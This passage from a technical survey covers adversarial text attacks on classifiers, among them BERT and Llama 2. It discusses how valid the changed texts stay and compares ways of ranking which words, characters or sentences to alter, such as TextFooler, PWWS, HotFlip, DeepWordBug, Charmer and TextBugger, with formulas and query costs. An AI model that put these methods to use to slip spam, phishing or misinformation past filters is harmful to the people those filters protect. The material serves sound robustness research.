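Researchers often cite two higher estimates of how many adversarial texts are invalid. The first is from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including sentiment and inference, to build a test set called AdvGLUE. Around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, according to the abstract.

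Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of those examples before any annotator saw them, because they failed to fool two other models or because more than 15% of the words had changed. Failing to fool another model does not make a text invalid. Five people then read each remaining text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original. They rejected 30% to 40% for low agreement and 20% to 30% for a changed label. The second range could apply to all the texts that people read or only to those with enough agreement, so between 44% and 70% failed the human check. This is a high failure rate, but part of it reflects disagreement among readers rather than a clear change of label.

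The same study has the best evidence on typos. Its typo attack, TextBugger, makes changes such as "foolish" to "fo01ish". Before any filtering, agreement among annotators on TextBugger's sentiment texts was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.12 to 0.29 for the other attacks. On the largest inference task, agreement was 0.53 for TextBugger and 0.24 to 0.39 for the others. Wang and colleagues kept the misspelled texts in the test set because people still agreed on what they meant. They did not have annotators check added sentences because they considered them valid by definition.

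The second figure is 56.5%, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite as the share of TextGrad's attacks that change the meaning of the sentence. Hou and colleagues introduced TextGrad, a gradient-based attack, but their paper does not contain this number. They took 100 film-review sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully, and asked four annotators to label the 200 changed texts as positive or negative. On average, the annotators' labels matched the original for 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's. The 56.5% is the remainder for TextGrad, so it is the share of texts whose sentiment label changed. The share whose meaning changed in some way could be higher.

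Even 43.5% is below the 50% that guessing would give, so annotators saw the opposite sentiment more often than the original. But the sample was small and included no unchanged sentences to show how often the annotators disagreed with the dataset's labels. Hou and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

### Validity checks since 2025

Newer studies still find large differences between methods. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) found in a human evaluation that 7% of the attack's texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. It suggests that replacements from a masked language model, including antonyms, caused many of the changes in meaning, and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. All the texts came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted a model trained to resist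 attacks, which may have led the search to more drastic edits.

Rewriting whole claims with a large language model appears to preserve labels better. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tested 23 persuasion techniques and had annotators judge whether the rewritten claims kept their original true or false label. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases. These fifteen preserved it in 90.22% of cases, and most of the failures were claims that had become ambiguous rather than switched from true to false. Because the researchers used this same check to choose the techniques, the rate for new claims is probably a little lower.

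The test for validity also depends on the task. In question answering, a changed passage is valid if a person can still find the answer in it. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) therefore asked two people to mark the shortest answer in the changed passage or leave it blank, and a third person settled disagreements. For statements about personal experiences, *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) gave 244 people a summary of the event and asked how realistic each statement was. They found the changed statements as realistic as the originals. This supports the claim that the changes stayed close to the event, but a statement can fit a summary and still differ from the original in its details.

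Some researchers now also use language models to evaluate texts. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used automatic measures, ChatGPT and four human evaluators. A language model can evaluate far more texts than a small human panel, but it may share the victim model's weaknesses, so its judgements need checking against human ones.

### Whether readers may notice the change

Researchers disagree about whether an attack only has to preserve meaning or must also keep readers from suspecting that anyone has altered the text. The choice matters most for typos, because a reader can see that "flim" is wrong and still know that it means "film".

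*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* takes the stricter position, arguing that fake news, spam and phishing have to get past a filter and then convince a person. A phishing email with odd wording might fool the filter but still fail because it makes the recipient suspicious. The study left out character attacks on the grounds that people spot misspellings easily and a spelling checker can reverse them.

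Abad Rocamora and colleagues weaken the objection about spelling checkers. They found that these defences work only if the attacker follows strict rules about which characters may change. When they relaxed one rule, the success rate of their character attack rose from 0.96% to 98.09%. They also define an imperceptible change as one that neither alters a person's answer nor makes anyone suspect an attack, and they keep the edit distance small to control for this. But readers can still notice a small edit. Most would immediately spot "flim" in place of "film", though the two are only two edits apart.

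Morris and colleagues treat suspicion as a separate constraint that matters only in some settings. A misspelling that nobody would question in a young child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. People who download an illegally shared document may know that someone altered it to get past a filter, and not care as long as they can read it. Morris and colleagues also hold that a typo preserves the meaning as long as readers can correct it, and that a text with only a few typos may not look suspicious.

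The stricter rule, which excludes typos because people notice them, would also exclude many of the synonym swaps that word-level attacks make. When Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with TextFooler's versions, workers told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tighter limits on similarity and grammar reduced this to 58.8%. In the larger study, readers judged most of the changed texts to be computer-altered.

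The stricter rule makes sense when an attack has to deceive a reader as well as a model. When the aim is to test whether a classifier gives the right answer, it matters more that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. People write "flim" by accident, and a sentiment classifier that calls a negative review positive because of it is wrong even if readers notice the typo. A tester who accepts typos should still check that readers can recover the words, because a low edit distance does not show that they can.

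## Where to change: ranking words and subwords

An attacker who wants to change few words needs to know which ones to try first. Most word-level attacks, including TextFooler, rank words by an importance score, which estimates how much each word matters to the victim model's answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced TextFooler, argues that only a few words strongly influence the model's answer, so an attack that starts with them should need fewer edits and keep more of the meaning.

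Ranking words by how much the model relies on them assumes that those words are also worth changing, which isn't always true. Some scores instead measure how far an attacker can lower the probability of the right answer by replacing a word.

### Removing or hiding the word

TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class y falls:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)

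where x∖w is the text without the word w. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the word scores 0.30. A text of W words takes W + 1 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion. TextFooler removes stop words from the ranking only after it has scored them, so it spends queries on them too.

If the deletion flips the answer to another class ȳ, TextFooler adds the rise in that class's probability:

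I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_ȳ(x∖w) − F_ȳ(x)]

With two classes, the extra term never changes the ranking, because it only doubles the scores of words whose deletion flips the answer, and those words already had the largest drops. With more classes, it can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier gives a story 0.50 for business (the right class), 0.30 for sport and 0.20 for science. Deleting one word changes these to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the answer is still business and the word scores 0.15. Deleting another changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Business drops by only 0.10, but the answer flips to sport, so sport's rise of 0.15 is added and the word scores 0.25, which ranks it above the first.

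Masking works in the same way, except that a placeholder for an unknown word takes the word's place:

S(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with w masked)

It also takes W + 1 queries and keeps the length of the text and the positions of the other words. Some attacks instead measure the drop in the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When the model is almost certain, the probability may barely move while the logit changes noticeably.

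### Trying the replacements

PWWS, an attack from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, also tests what the attacker could put in the word's place. It tries every candidate c for a word and keeps the largest drop:

ΔP(w) = max over c of [F_y(x) − F_y(x with c in place of w)]

It then multiplies this by a weight based on the masking scores:

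H(w) = ΔP(w) × e^S(w) / Σ e^S(v)

The sum runs over all the words v in the text, so the weights add up to 1. Words without any candidates drop out of the ranking. Two masking scores in the same text can differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times another. The best drops can differ by a much larger factor, so they usually determine the order.

TAMPERS (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*) leaves out the weight and ranks words by ΔP(w) alone. Zhao and colleagues describe this as approximating the gradient of the model's output over the search space, so the score reflects only changes the attack could make.

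With W words and T candidates per word, this ranking takes W × T + 1 queries, and PWWS takes another W for the masking scores. TAMPERS allows up to 50 candidates per content word. Ranking the words in a review with 100 content words could therefore take 5,001 queries, compared with 101 for masking the same words. The attack saves some queries later because the ranking has already identified the best candidate for each word, and checking each further edit takes only one query.

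Against BERT, TAMPERS succeeded on 93.4% of film reviews and changed 9.6% of the words on average, while TextFooler succeeded on 92.8% and changed 18.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not test the score separately, and TAMPERS also differs from TextFooler by taking candidates from both WordNet and HowNet and by adding a second stage that puts back as many of the original words as it can. That stage starts from texts that already fool the model, so it cannot raise the success rate, but it may account for much of the difference in words changed.

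### Gradients and subword scores

An attacker with white-box access can rank words by the size of the gradient:

G(w) = ‖∂L/∂e_w‖

where L is the model's error (its loss) on the text and e_w is the word's embedding. One forward and one backward pass give the score for every word, however long the text is. A large value means that a small movement of the embedding could change the error a lot. But replacing a word moves the embedding a long way in one particular direction, and the score doesn't show whether any candidate lies in a harmful direction.

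The model computes a gradient for each token, so a word made of several tokens has several gradients, which Yoo and colleagues average to score the word. Suppose the three tokens of "lichens" have gradient norms of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The word scores 0.4 and ranks below a single-token word that scores 0.5, even though the first token of "lichens" has a larger gradient norm than that word. Averaging suits an attack that must replace whole words, while a subword attack can rank the tokens themselves.

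The order of averaging and taking norms also affects a word's score. If a word's two tokens have equal and opposite gradients, averaging the gradients first gives the word a score of zero, whereas averaging their norms does not.

Deletion and masking avoid this problem at the word level, because the attacker can remove all of a word's tokens at once. For single subwords, deletion can be misleading. Removing "ich" from "Lichens" leaves "Lens", so a model that receives the result as text reads a different word, and the score partly measures the effect of that word. Masking the token keeps the other pieces apart, but it requires access to the token sequence.

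### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "Avoid this painfully slow film" a 0.90 probability of being negative. All probabilities in this example are invented. In the PWWS column, masking a word is assumed to have the same effect as deleting it.

| Word | Probability after deletion | Deletion score | Best replacement | Probability after replacement | Best-replacement score | PWWS score |
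|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.72 | 0.18 | Skip | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| this | 0.89 | 0.01 | None (stop word) | – | – | – |
| painfully | 0.80 | 0.10 | achingly | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.068 |
| slow | 0.60 | 0.30 | sluggish | 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 | picture | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.014 |

Ranking by deletion puts "slow" first, then "Avoid", "painfully" and "film". The best-replacement score puts "painfully" first, then "film" and "Avoid", with "slow" last. The classifier relies heavily on "slow", but the synonyms of a negative word tend to be negative too. "Achingly" also appears in praise such as "achingly beautiful", so a classifier might score it as more positive than "painfully". PWWS gives the same order as the best-replacement score because its weights range only from 0.18 to 0.24.

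If the effects of the edits are additive, an attack that follows the deletion ranking needs three edits. It leaves "slow" alone because no candidate helps, then lowers the probability to 0.86 with "Skip", 0.51 with "achingly" and 0.43 with "picture". An attack that follows the best-replacement ranking needs only "achingly" and "picture", which lower it to 0.47.

With five candidates for each editable word, the deletion attack uses 6 queries for the ranking and 20 to test candidates, 26 in total. The other attack uses 21 for the ranking and one more to test the two edits together. On longer texts, the deletion attack usually needs fewer queries because it tests candidates only for the words it reaches before the answer changes.

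### The scores compared on the same victim

Yoo and colleagues tested four of these scores with the same candidates and constraints. The table shows their results on 500 film reviews with BERT as the victim model. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries.

| Score | Word-embedding candidates | HowNet candidates | WordNet candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.0%, 29 | 53.6%, 59 | 54.0%, 40 |
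| Masking | 17.8%, 28 | 53.6%, 58 | 55.6%, 40 |
| PWWS | 21.0%, 41 | 73.6%, 205 | 58.2%, 71 |
| Gradient norm | 19.8%, 14 | 56.6%, 46 | 53.4%, 24 |

PWWS had the highest success rate with all three sets of candidates. Its lead over masking was 20 points with HowNet and about 3 with the other two. The query counts suggest that HowNet offered far more candidates per word, so there was more to learn from trying them. The constraints may also have widened the lead, because the HowNet attack had to keep the whole text similar to the original, and an early edit with little effect used up some of the permitted change.

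On longer business reviews from Yelp, PWWS gained less from its extra queries. With HowNet candidates, its success rate was 95.1% using 1,300 queries, while masking reached 92.3% using 344. The gradient score reached only 77.6%, which is evidence against Jin and colleagues' claim that choosing words is trivial for an attacker who can see the gradients.

Ren and colleagues had found a larger benefit on older models. Against a small convolutional network on long film reviews, an attack that ranked words by masking lowered accuracy to 9.64% and changed 14.38% of the words, while PWWS lowered it to 5.50% and changed 3.81%. On news articles, the same type of network kept 59.70% accuracy under the masking attack and 56.72% under PWWS. The ranking may not explain the whole difference, because PWWS could also swap names of people and places, while the masking attack took its candidates from WordNet.

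### Cheaper rankings

Ranking accounts for a fairly small share of an attack's queries. With BERT as the victim, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries on average for a 215-word film review, and only about 215 of them were for ranking. For 20-word film reviews, ranking took about 20 of 166 queries. Most of the other queries test replacements, so a ranking method that uses fewer queries can still increase the total if it leads the attack to try more words.

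*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the victim, using a ranker trained on a similar set of texts. One network, the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each training text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. The selector learns to pick the words that carry the most information about the label. The attacker discards the second network and uses the selector's scores to rank words in the texts under attack. For example, a selector trained on Yelp reviews can rank the words in film reviews.

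Against BERT on the long film reviews, the average number of queries fell from 980.5 with TextFooler to 873.5, and accuracy under attack was almost the same (11.88% and 11.32%). Skipping the queries used for ranking should have saved about 215, but the attack saved only 107. It also changed more words, 22 on average instead of 18.7, which suggests that its weaker ranking led to extra queries that offset the rest of the saving. On short film reviews, the average number of queries rose from 181.6 to 184.1.

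In a follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector on the victim model's outputs instead of the dataset's labels. This lowered the number of queries in three of four tests, such as from 402.5 to 345.6 for a convolutional network on long film reviews. In the fourth test, with an LSTM on the same reviews, the number rose from 440.2 to 652.7.

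These averages exclude the queries needed to collect the victim's answers. Labelling a training set of 25,000 reviews takes 25,000 queries. In the test on Amazon reviews with the convolutional network, the new selector saved 14 queries per text, so the attacker would have to attack about 1,800 texts to save as many queries as the labelling used.

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reuse queries the attacker has already made. Their attack starts with TextFooler's deletion ranking and stores every altered text along with whether it fooled the victim. A logistic regression then learns which words tend to occur in successful attempts, and its coefficients become the importance scores. Li and Yang point out that these scores no longer measure how much a word contributes to the victim's prediction.

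On long film reviews with BERT, this ranking alone reduced the average number of queries from 1,134 to 430. It also lowered accuracy under attack from 13.6% to 12.1%, but raised the share of words changed from 6.1% to 8.7%. The reduction of 704 queries is more than three times the number the deletion ranking uses, so most of it must come from testing fewer replacements. One likely reason is that the regression favours words with useful substitutes, while TextFooler uses queries on important words that it then has to leave unchanged.

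*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) gives each word a single score and reuses it in every text. It puts three masks on each side of the word, as in "[mask] [mask] [mask] dumb [mask] [mask] [mask]", and records the victim model's confidence in the original label. The word "dumb" therefore needs only one query, the first time it appears. The table compares CRank with ordinary masking, averaged over two victim models, a convolutional network and an LSTM.

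| Dataset | Average length | Masking: success, queries | CRank: success, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 17 words | 75.92%, 23 | 75.59%, 12 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 266 words | 73.17%, 233 | 62.79%, 43 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 38 words | 51.53%, 50 | 59.37%, 21 |
| All three | | 66.87%, 102 | 65.91%, 25 |

On average, CRank saves three quarters of the queries and loses one point, but it loses 10 points on long reviews and gains 8 on news. A fixed score may work better for news topics because a word like "spacecraft" indicates science in almost any article, while the effect of "funny" in a review depends on the words around it. Chen and Liu also tried raising a word's score slightly after each success and lowering it after each failure, which improved the success rate by only 0.2 points.

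### Masking and LIME in the BeamAttack study

A ranking method that takes more queries might also be worthwhile if it identified the right words more reliably. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* tested this with LIME, a general method for explaining a model's predictions. LIME creates many versions of a text with different words altered, queries the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions, using each word's coefficient as its importance score. LIME normally uses 5,000 versions per text, but the researchers used 500 to save queries.

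The BeamAttack paper compares two ways of ranking words, LIME and the drop in the logit when a mask replaces the word. BeamAttack follows several partly changed texts at once instead of one, and the beam size is how many it keeps. The BODEGA score combines the attack's success with similarity of meaning and spelling, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Task and victim | LIME: BODEGA score, queries | Masking: BODEGA score, queries |
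|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, BiLSTM | 0.751, 2,597 | 0.764, 1,549 |
| News bias, BiLSTM | 0.891, 1,529 | 0.903, 666 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.538, 16,343 | 0.687, 5,947 |
| Fact checking, BERT | 0.804, 5,520 | 0.779, 733 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.811, 557 | 0.811, 112 |
| Covid-19 claims, RoBERTa, beam size 40 | 0.486, 9,714 | 0.585, 5,505 |
| Covid-19 claims, RoBERTa, beam size 10 | 0.550, 1,858 | 0.532, 973 |

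LIME needed 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries as masking. It had a clearly higher BODEGA score in only two of the seven comparisons, and one of those two results reversed with a larger beam. In every comparison except rumours, both methods succeeded on at least 99% of the texts, so the differences in score mostly reflect how close the changed texts stayed to the originals. On rumours, the success rate was 70% with LIME and 90% with masking.

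For its main results, the study used masking in 12 of 15 combinations of task and victim model. It used LIME for BERT on fact checking and for BERT and RoBERTa on news bias. The researchers chose these settings using samples of 10 to 50 texts, and preferred masking when LIME's advantage was small. The results show that masking is a sensible default, but they are too limited to show which tasks suit LIME.

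### Is an important word a good word to change?

For some edits, a word's importance and its ease of attack are nearly the same. Chen and Liu changed words by inserting an invisible character or swapping in a look-alike letter. The models they attacked took whole words from a fixed list as input, so either edit turned the word into an unknown one. Masking a word therefore predicted the effect of the edit almost exactly. A model that uses subwords would still receive pieces of the misspelled word, and the tests with single-character tokens described earlier suggest that a capable model can often recover the original.

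In a synonym attack, an important word may have no usable substitute. "Slow" had the highest deletion score in the invented review, but none of its candidates helped. An attack can skip such a word, but only after wasting queries on its candidates. Trying the replacements before ranking keeps such words from being ranked first, but it takes more queries overall. The benefit can be large. In the test with HowNet candidates, PWWS, which ranks this way, had a 20-point lead, while masking was only about 5 points better than a random order.

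However, a best-replacement score favours words with a very damaging candidate, and a candidate may be damaging because it changes the meaning. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, TAMPERS flips BERT's answer by changing "a good film" to "a harmless film", which is much weaker praise. Stricter constraints can remove such candidates before the attack computes the scores. Ranking by deletion or masking doesn't favour these words, but the attack can still pick the same replacement once it reaches the word.

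Deletion can also produce unnatural text. "Avoid this painfully film" is ungrammatical, so part of the change in the model's answer may come from the broken sentence rather than the loss of "slow". Masking keeps the sentence's structure but adds a symbol that ordinary reviews don't contain. Still, either method only needs to rank the words in the right order, not measure each drop accurately. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT, the success rates of deletion and masking differed by at most 1.6 points on either set of reviews, so the choice between them seems to matter little, though both could misjudge the same words. Best-replacement scores largely avoid the problem of unnatural text because each query tests a text that the attack could use.

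All these scores except LIME's come from changing one word at a time, so they can miss words that matter only in combination. In Chen and Liu's example, a convolutional network labelled the phrase "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife" negative with a confidence of 0.96. Masking "taxes" alone lowered this to 0.71, "year's" to 0.84 and "ex-wife" to 0.88. The ranking therefore puts "taxes" and "year's" first, but masking both left the confidence at 0.62. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" lowered it to 0.49 and changed the label, although adding their separate drops would have predicted a confidence of 0.63.

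Repetition can hide important words in a similar way. If a review calls a film "dull, tedious and boring", deleting any one of these words may change little because the other two remain. LIME partly addresses this by altering several words at once, but its linear model still gives each word a single score. Scoring the remaining words again after each edit is a more direct remedy. When Chen and Liu did this, the average success rate rose by 11 points, but the attack needed two and a half times as many queries.

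## Where to change: ranking characters and sentences

Scores that rank words carry over only partly to characters and sentences. A 220-word review might have 1,200 characters and eleven sentences. An attacker who edits characters has about 2,400 positions to test, because the gaps between characters count too. An attacker who rewrites sentences has only eleven positions, but can rewrite each sentence in almost unlimited ways.

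### Estimating every character flip at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to avoid testing characters one by one. The attack needs white-box access to a model that reads single characters. The model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for that character is 1 and the others are 0.

Replacing the character a with b, which the paper calls a flip, changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1. If J is the model's loss, the estimated effect of the flip at position i is

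ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

where x_i(b) is the entry for b at that position. HotFlip picks the position and the new character that give the largest estimate. Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for "d", 0.4 for "n" and 1.5 for "P". Changing "d" to "n" should raise the loss by about 0.2, and changing it to "P" by about 1.3.

One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all flips. The film review has 43 letters with 25 alternatives each, so an attacker without gradients would need 1,075 queries to test the same flips. Unlike the gradient norm, the estimate scores each candidate separately. But it is a linear approximation, so the flip with the highest estimate may not be the most harmful.

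Insertions and deletions shift the later characters of the word, so HotFlip treats each one as a chain of flips and adds up the estimates for those flips. Adding a letter at the end of "film" counts as one flip, while adding one at the start counts as five. Longer chains tend to have larger sums, so the attack divides each sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level news classifier, letting it change at most 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when they counted only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one article, replacing "mood" with "mooP" was enough to change the label from world news (57%) to science and technology (95%). The attack also used beam search to combine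 edits, so these results aren't due to the ranking alone.

The method doesn't work for characters in a subword model such as BERT, because the model has no inputs for single characters, and the gradient at the original tokens doesn't cover the new tokens that a changed letter creates. The same formula can rank swaps of whole tokens or words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied it to a word-level sentiment classifier, with strict limits to preserve meaning, they found only 41 adversarial texts with one or two changed words, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

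They suggest that character-level models are easy to mislead because these models compute an embedding for any string of letters. When "local" became "loral", the nearest word in their model was "moral". This seems to conflict with the earlier tests, in which a character-level model withstood noise better than subword models. But those tests used random noise, whereas an attacker picks the most harmful typos, and the two studies used very different models.

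### Ranking words and then misspelling them

Without gradients, an attacker can rank the words first and then misspell those at the top of the list. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, which works this way. They propose four scores. The first, Replace-1, is the masking score from the previous section. The other three, for the word x_i in a text of n words, are as follows, where F is the model's output for the original class:

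Head(x_i) = F(x₁ … x_i) − F(x₁ … x_{i−1})

Tail(x_i) = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_{i+1} … x_n)

Combined(x_i) = Head(x_i) + λ × Tail(x_i)

The head score measures what a word adds to the text before it, and the tail score measures what it adds to the text after it. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my", and its tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". λ is the weight of the tail score.

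Gao and colleagues designed the head score for recurrent networks. These networks read a text in order, so one pass can give the output after every word. An attacker who sees only the final output would need a separate query for each prefix of the text.

The table compares these scores with random choice and a gradient ranking. It shows the average relative drop in accuracy over eight datasets of news, reviews, emails and other texts, with an edit distance of at most 30. A drop from 90% to 45% accuracy counts as 50%.

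| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Gradient | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |

For the character-level network, the scores ranked characters instead of words. The head score was hardly better than random choice, perhaps because one more letter of an unfinished word gives the model little information. Replace-1, the only one of the four scores that keeps the rest of the text in place, worked best.

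In the gradient column for the LSTM, the paper lists a 10.13% drop in accuracy on news articles, but the accuracies it reports, 90.5% before the attack and 48.5% after, give a relative drop of 46.4%. If those accuracies are right, the average for the gradient ranking is 21.0%, still far below the others.

The edit limit is also generous for short texts. The news articles average 41 words, so 30 one-letter substitutions can misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average article. It is hard to see why misspelling that many random words lowered accuracy by only 1.33%. The advantage over random choice is more convincing on the spam emails, which average 190 words. The tail score lowered the LSTM's accuracy on them from 96.4% to 25.8%, while random choice lowered it to 67.8%.

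*FastWordBug* (2020) uses each word's part of speech as a clue to its importance, which reduces the computation needed for ranking. The paper reports that the attack makes far fewer calls to the model and is still effective.

DeepWordBug picks the position inside the word at random. This weakened the attack little against the word-level LSTM, which turned almost every misspelled word into the same "unknown" symbol. Gao and colleagues found that substituting, deleting and inserting a letter worked about equally well, while swapping two letters did worse because each swap uses up two edits. The choice of letter matters more against a subword model, which splits a word into different tokens depending on the typo.

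*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reduces the role of chance by making up to five versions of each word and keeping the one that most lowers the probability of the right answer. Four versions are made by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent letters, or replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or one from a nearby key. The fifth replaces the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. For "foolish", the versions include "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The attack still chooses at random which letter to delete or which pair to swap, so it tries only a few of the possible positions.

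### Testing every character position

Charmer, the 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks the character positions themselves and needs no gradients. It works as follows:

1. Mark the gaps before, between and after the characters. "Film" becomes _f_i_l_m_, with nine positions. A text of S characters has 2S + 1.
2. Put a test character, a space, at one position at a time. In a gap, this inserts a space. At a letter, it replaces the letter. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
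3. Query the model on each of these texts and compute the loss, which is the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class.
4. Keep the n positions with the highest loss.
5. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion, and keep the text with the highest loss.

If the model still answers correctly, Charmer repeats all the steps on the changed text. An earlier attack from 2020 also tested characters one by one but skipped the gaps between them, so it could not insert characters.

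The film review has 53 characters, including spaces and the full stop, and therefore 107 positions. With an alphabet of 70 characters, trying every candidate at every position would take up to 7,597 queries for the first edit. With n = 20, ranking the positions takes 107 queries and testing the candidates takes up to 1,420, for a total of up to 1,527. The saving grows with the length of the text, because step 5 takes the same number of queries however many positions there are.

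To see whether the ranking helps, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared its top n positions with n random ones. They attacked BERT on SST-2, whose reviews have about 214 positions on average and 489 at most, allowing only one edit per text. The ranking gave a much higher success rate at every value of n they tried, from 1 to 70, and added about 0.25 seconds per text. Success kept rising with n, but only slightly beyond 20, so their main experiments used n = 20, less than a tenth of the positions in an average review.

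Testing more positions also leads to smaller changes. On news articles with BERT as the victim, Charmer succeeded on 95.86% of texts with n = 1 and on 98.51% with n = 20. The average edit distance fell from 4.85 to 3.68, while the time per text rose from 3.12 to 8.74 seconds.

A space is an imperfect test, however, because other characters can have very different effects at the same position. BERT's tokeniser ignores extra spaces, so adding one after "film" changes nothing in the model's input. That position would rank below every position where the test raised the loss, and Charmer might discard it. Yet inserting "s" there gives "films", the edit that flipped BERT's classification of the review.

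For Llama 2, where each query takes longer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues returned to a two-stage ranking. They masked each token to find the most important ones, ranked only the character positions inside those tokens, and set n to 1. This can miss a good position in a token that seems unimportant, and they warn that judging characters by the importance of their tokens can lead to poor choices.

### Choosing a sentence to rewrite

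TextBugger narrows the search on long texts by ranking sentences before words. Li and colleagues argue that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few express the opinion. The attack gives the victim model each sentence s by itself and uses the probability of the whole text's class y as the score:

C(s) = F_y(s)

It drops every sentence that the model assigns to a different class, sorts the rest from highest to lowest, and then ranks the words within each sentence by deletion.

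Suppose a negative review reads "I saw it on a Tuesday. The acting is fine. The plot is dull and far too long." Classified separately, the three sentences might get probabilities of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.97 for "negative". TextBugger would skip the second sentence and start with the third. In a review with 11 sentences of 20 words each, ranking the sentences takes 11 queries and ranking the words in the top-ranked sentence takes about 20 more, compared with about 220 to rank all the words. Ranking sentences first saves no queries if the attack has to work through every sentence.

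A sentence can also mean something different out of context. In "Everyone promised me a masterpiece. They were wrong.", the first sentence sounds positive by itself, so TextBugger would probably drop it even though it is part of the complaint. Deleting each sentence from the full text would take the same number of queries and keep the context, but repetition can hide important sentences just as it hides important words.

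Li and colleagues compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug on ten commercial services and other models. TextBugger was roughly 5 to 15 times as fast on long film reviews and 2 to 12 times as fast on short ones. Sentence ranking should produce a larger gain on long texts, but TextBugger also picks better misspellings and stops as soon as the answer flips. On the long reviews, it changed 1.2% to 8.9% of the words, while DeepWordBug changed 10%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of sentence ranking from these other differences.

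TextBugger uses the sentence ranking only to find words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) rewrites whole sentences. A paraphrasing program produces up to 15 versions of each sentence, and the attack discards those too far from the original in meaning. It then tries the remaining versions of every sentence and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class. For a text with eleven sentences, one round takes up to 165 queries. The attack has no separate ranking step because it chooses both where to edit and what to write by testing the paraphrases.

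The same attack does use gradients to choose words, picking the five with the largest gradient norms in each round. Lei and colleagues consider gradients less reliable for sentences, because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words. The gradient for the twelfth word of the original may then refer to a different word in the paraphrase, or to none.

Rewriting the right sentence can have a large effect. In a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer, the attack changed a remark that the pricing beat "some of the big name conglomerates out there" to "some of the big names below". This switched an LSTM's prediction from positive to negative, with 100% confidence both times. Across all the reviews, changing 10% of the words fooled the LSTM on about 5% of the texts. When the attack first rewrote 60% of the sentences, it fooled the LSTM on almost 60% of the texts. This comparison varies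 the number of sentences rewritten, so it doesn't measure the value of picking the right ones.

When the input is a single sentence, the attacker only has to decide how to rewrite it. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to paraphrase a sentence to fit a given template, which specifies the top two levels of the paraphrase's grammatical structure. One template turns "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a sentence that starts with "when the time comes". For each text, they picked ten templates at random from the twenty most common and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten paraphrases fooled the model.

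Not every template suits every sentence. Another template turned the burglar sentence into a question about getting a good burglar, which changed its meaning. In a separate check of 100 paraphrases, human judges rated 18.3% as not paraphrases and another 19.3% as ungrammatical. Trying more templates gives the attack more chances to succeed, including with invalid texts.

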